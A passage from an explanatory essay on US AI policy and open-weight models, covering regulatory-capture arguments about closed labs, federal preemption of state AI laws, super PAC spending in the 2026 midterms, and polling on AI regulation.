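American courts would be a serious obstacle to censorship, since the First Amendment severely limits the government's power to suppress opinions. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act wouldn't help a censor much either, because they concern catastrophic risks. The Trump administration has shown that officials can cut off a model without a new department. In June, after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two models offline, Sacks presented the administration's side and said "the ball is in Anthropic's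 court".

Anyone who shares Sacks's fear has a good reason to want open weights, because a regulator can't censor a model that someone has already downloaded.

### Do closed laboratories want to burden open rivals?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI, free open models limit what a closed laboratory can charge. A rule with high fixed costs, or one that a developer can obey only while it controls its model, would burden open rivals more than the laboratory. By Stigler's argument, the laboratory could then profit from the rule while calling it a safety measure.

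Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, were behind it. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan of this kind, so the idea also had support outside AI companies.

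Closed laboratories have not consistently supported the rules that hurt open developers most, as they should if regulatory capture explained their behavior. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which was such a rule, while Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which spares small companies most of its duties and treats open and closed releases almost alike. In 2025 Amodei also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have saved Anthropic the cost of complying with them.

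This record is strong evidence against a shared plan among closed laboratories, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose proposal for mandatory reviews could delay open competitors more than Anthropic itself. IT-Online says that OpenAI and Anthropic are lobbying for more restrictions on open models, but OpenAI's public statements suggest otherwise. Altman said he was "glad to see" the July letter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he hadn't joined any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

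Reports differ on whether OpenAI signed the letter. Formosa Deportiva says it didn't, while Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) includes it among 32 signatories. The company may have joined after the first list appeared.

### What supporters of open models gain

Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models. Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. It invests in start-ups that can build on a free model instead of paying an AI lab. Microsoft has interests on both sides, because it rents out computing power to run open models but also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

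Sacks has financial interests too. CBS News lists SpaceX among his investments, and Musk runs an AI business under SpaceX that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. These interests don't make Sacks's argument about permission any better or worse, just as Amodei's don't affect the merits of his warnings about dangerous models.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) thinks the claim that regulation would help China win persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. He also disputes the claim, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He considers it unwise to give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. Someone who fears China could reply that delay is most dangerous when the lead is small. To settle this, they would need to know how much a particular rule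 slows companies down, which depends on the rule and not on who supports it.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Legal challenges had stalled the effort by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

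Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then published a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council supported it. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the union federation, criticised its limits on state law. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said federal law would take over the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois.

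Developers of open models have a good reason to want one national rule. A company can sell access to a closed model in Texas and withhold it from New York, but people in both states can download an open model from a public website. The open model's developer must therefore either meet the strictest state's rules or use a licence that excludes some states.

But the draft might not have helped open developers much. It let states keep their authority over models at or after deployment, and the FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as deployment, so a state could have argued that it could still restrict their release.

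### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on AI rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, wanted light federal rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes that side's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promote them. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, wanted stricter regulation.

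Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI, so their wins don't mean that voters preferred lighter rules.

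Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics as both parties turned against them. According to his figures, as given by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future's best-known success was defeating Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, in a House primary. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the race mobilised supporters of AI safety, according to NDTV Profit, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with Public First's help.

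HR NEWS reports that Leading the Future's donors included Joe Lonsdale, who has defended Thiel's warnings about a world state. There is no evidence that fear of world government decided how the network spent its money. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes federal preemption as a key dispute between the rival committees.

### What the new majorities mean for open models

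Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more House members to override him. They could also attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, as one analyst suggested to Reuters.

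Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is the most likely starting point, and she may advance it without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for companies whose AI does much of the work of building its own successors. These requirements would probably raise costs for companies that publish weights but not stop them from publishing.

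The change to preemption could matter more. States would be free to set stricter rules, and a strict rule in one large state could affect open releases everywhere. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, so more states may pass AI laws. So far, though, New York and Illinois have followed the milder SB 53, and Wiener, who will enter Congress, has already rewritten one bill in response to open developers' objections.

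### What voters have told pollsters

Americans want more control over AI, but recent polls have mostly covered its speed and safety in general. In October, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

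Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Another 14% wanted them to keep their present pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad, which also reported that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

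None of these questions mentions an international agreement or open models. Someone might want American companies to slow down but oppose a treaty with China, or want independent standards and still want to download models. Neither side can therefore cite the answers as public support for its position on treaties or open weights.

The midterm exit poll is also hard to interpret. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, but some of them may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.

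### Have the claims worked?

The second claim has worked best when critics pointed to a clause that an open developer couldn't obey, because a general warning that a bill will "stifle" open source doesn't identify anything for a drafter to fix. California's legislature narrowed SB 1047's shutdown requirement after such complaints, and SB 53 has none. A drafter might have made the same changes for practical reasons, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but critics had to point out the problem first.

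The European exemption is less clear evidence. Open developers wanted lighter treatment, but the European Commission's stated reason for the exemption is that open release already provides much of the required transparency. The FRONTIER Act is a counterexample. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it after several years of public argument about open models, and it included no exemption for them.

The world-government claim has had less visible influence. The leading bills in Congress would give no international body power over American developers, so opponents have had little to remove. The administration voted against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel and lost, but it still agreed later to talks with China. The claim may have discouraged officials from proposing a treaty, but doubts that China would join one would have discouraged them too.

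Both claims could backfire if they help block moderate rules and a disaster follows. House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. As written, it spares most open developers, but officials could extend it to them, and legislators might be less careful after an attack that killed people. SB 1047's opponents, by contrast, benefited from delay, because California passed a milder law a year after the veto.
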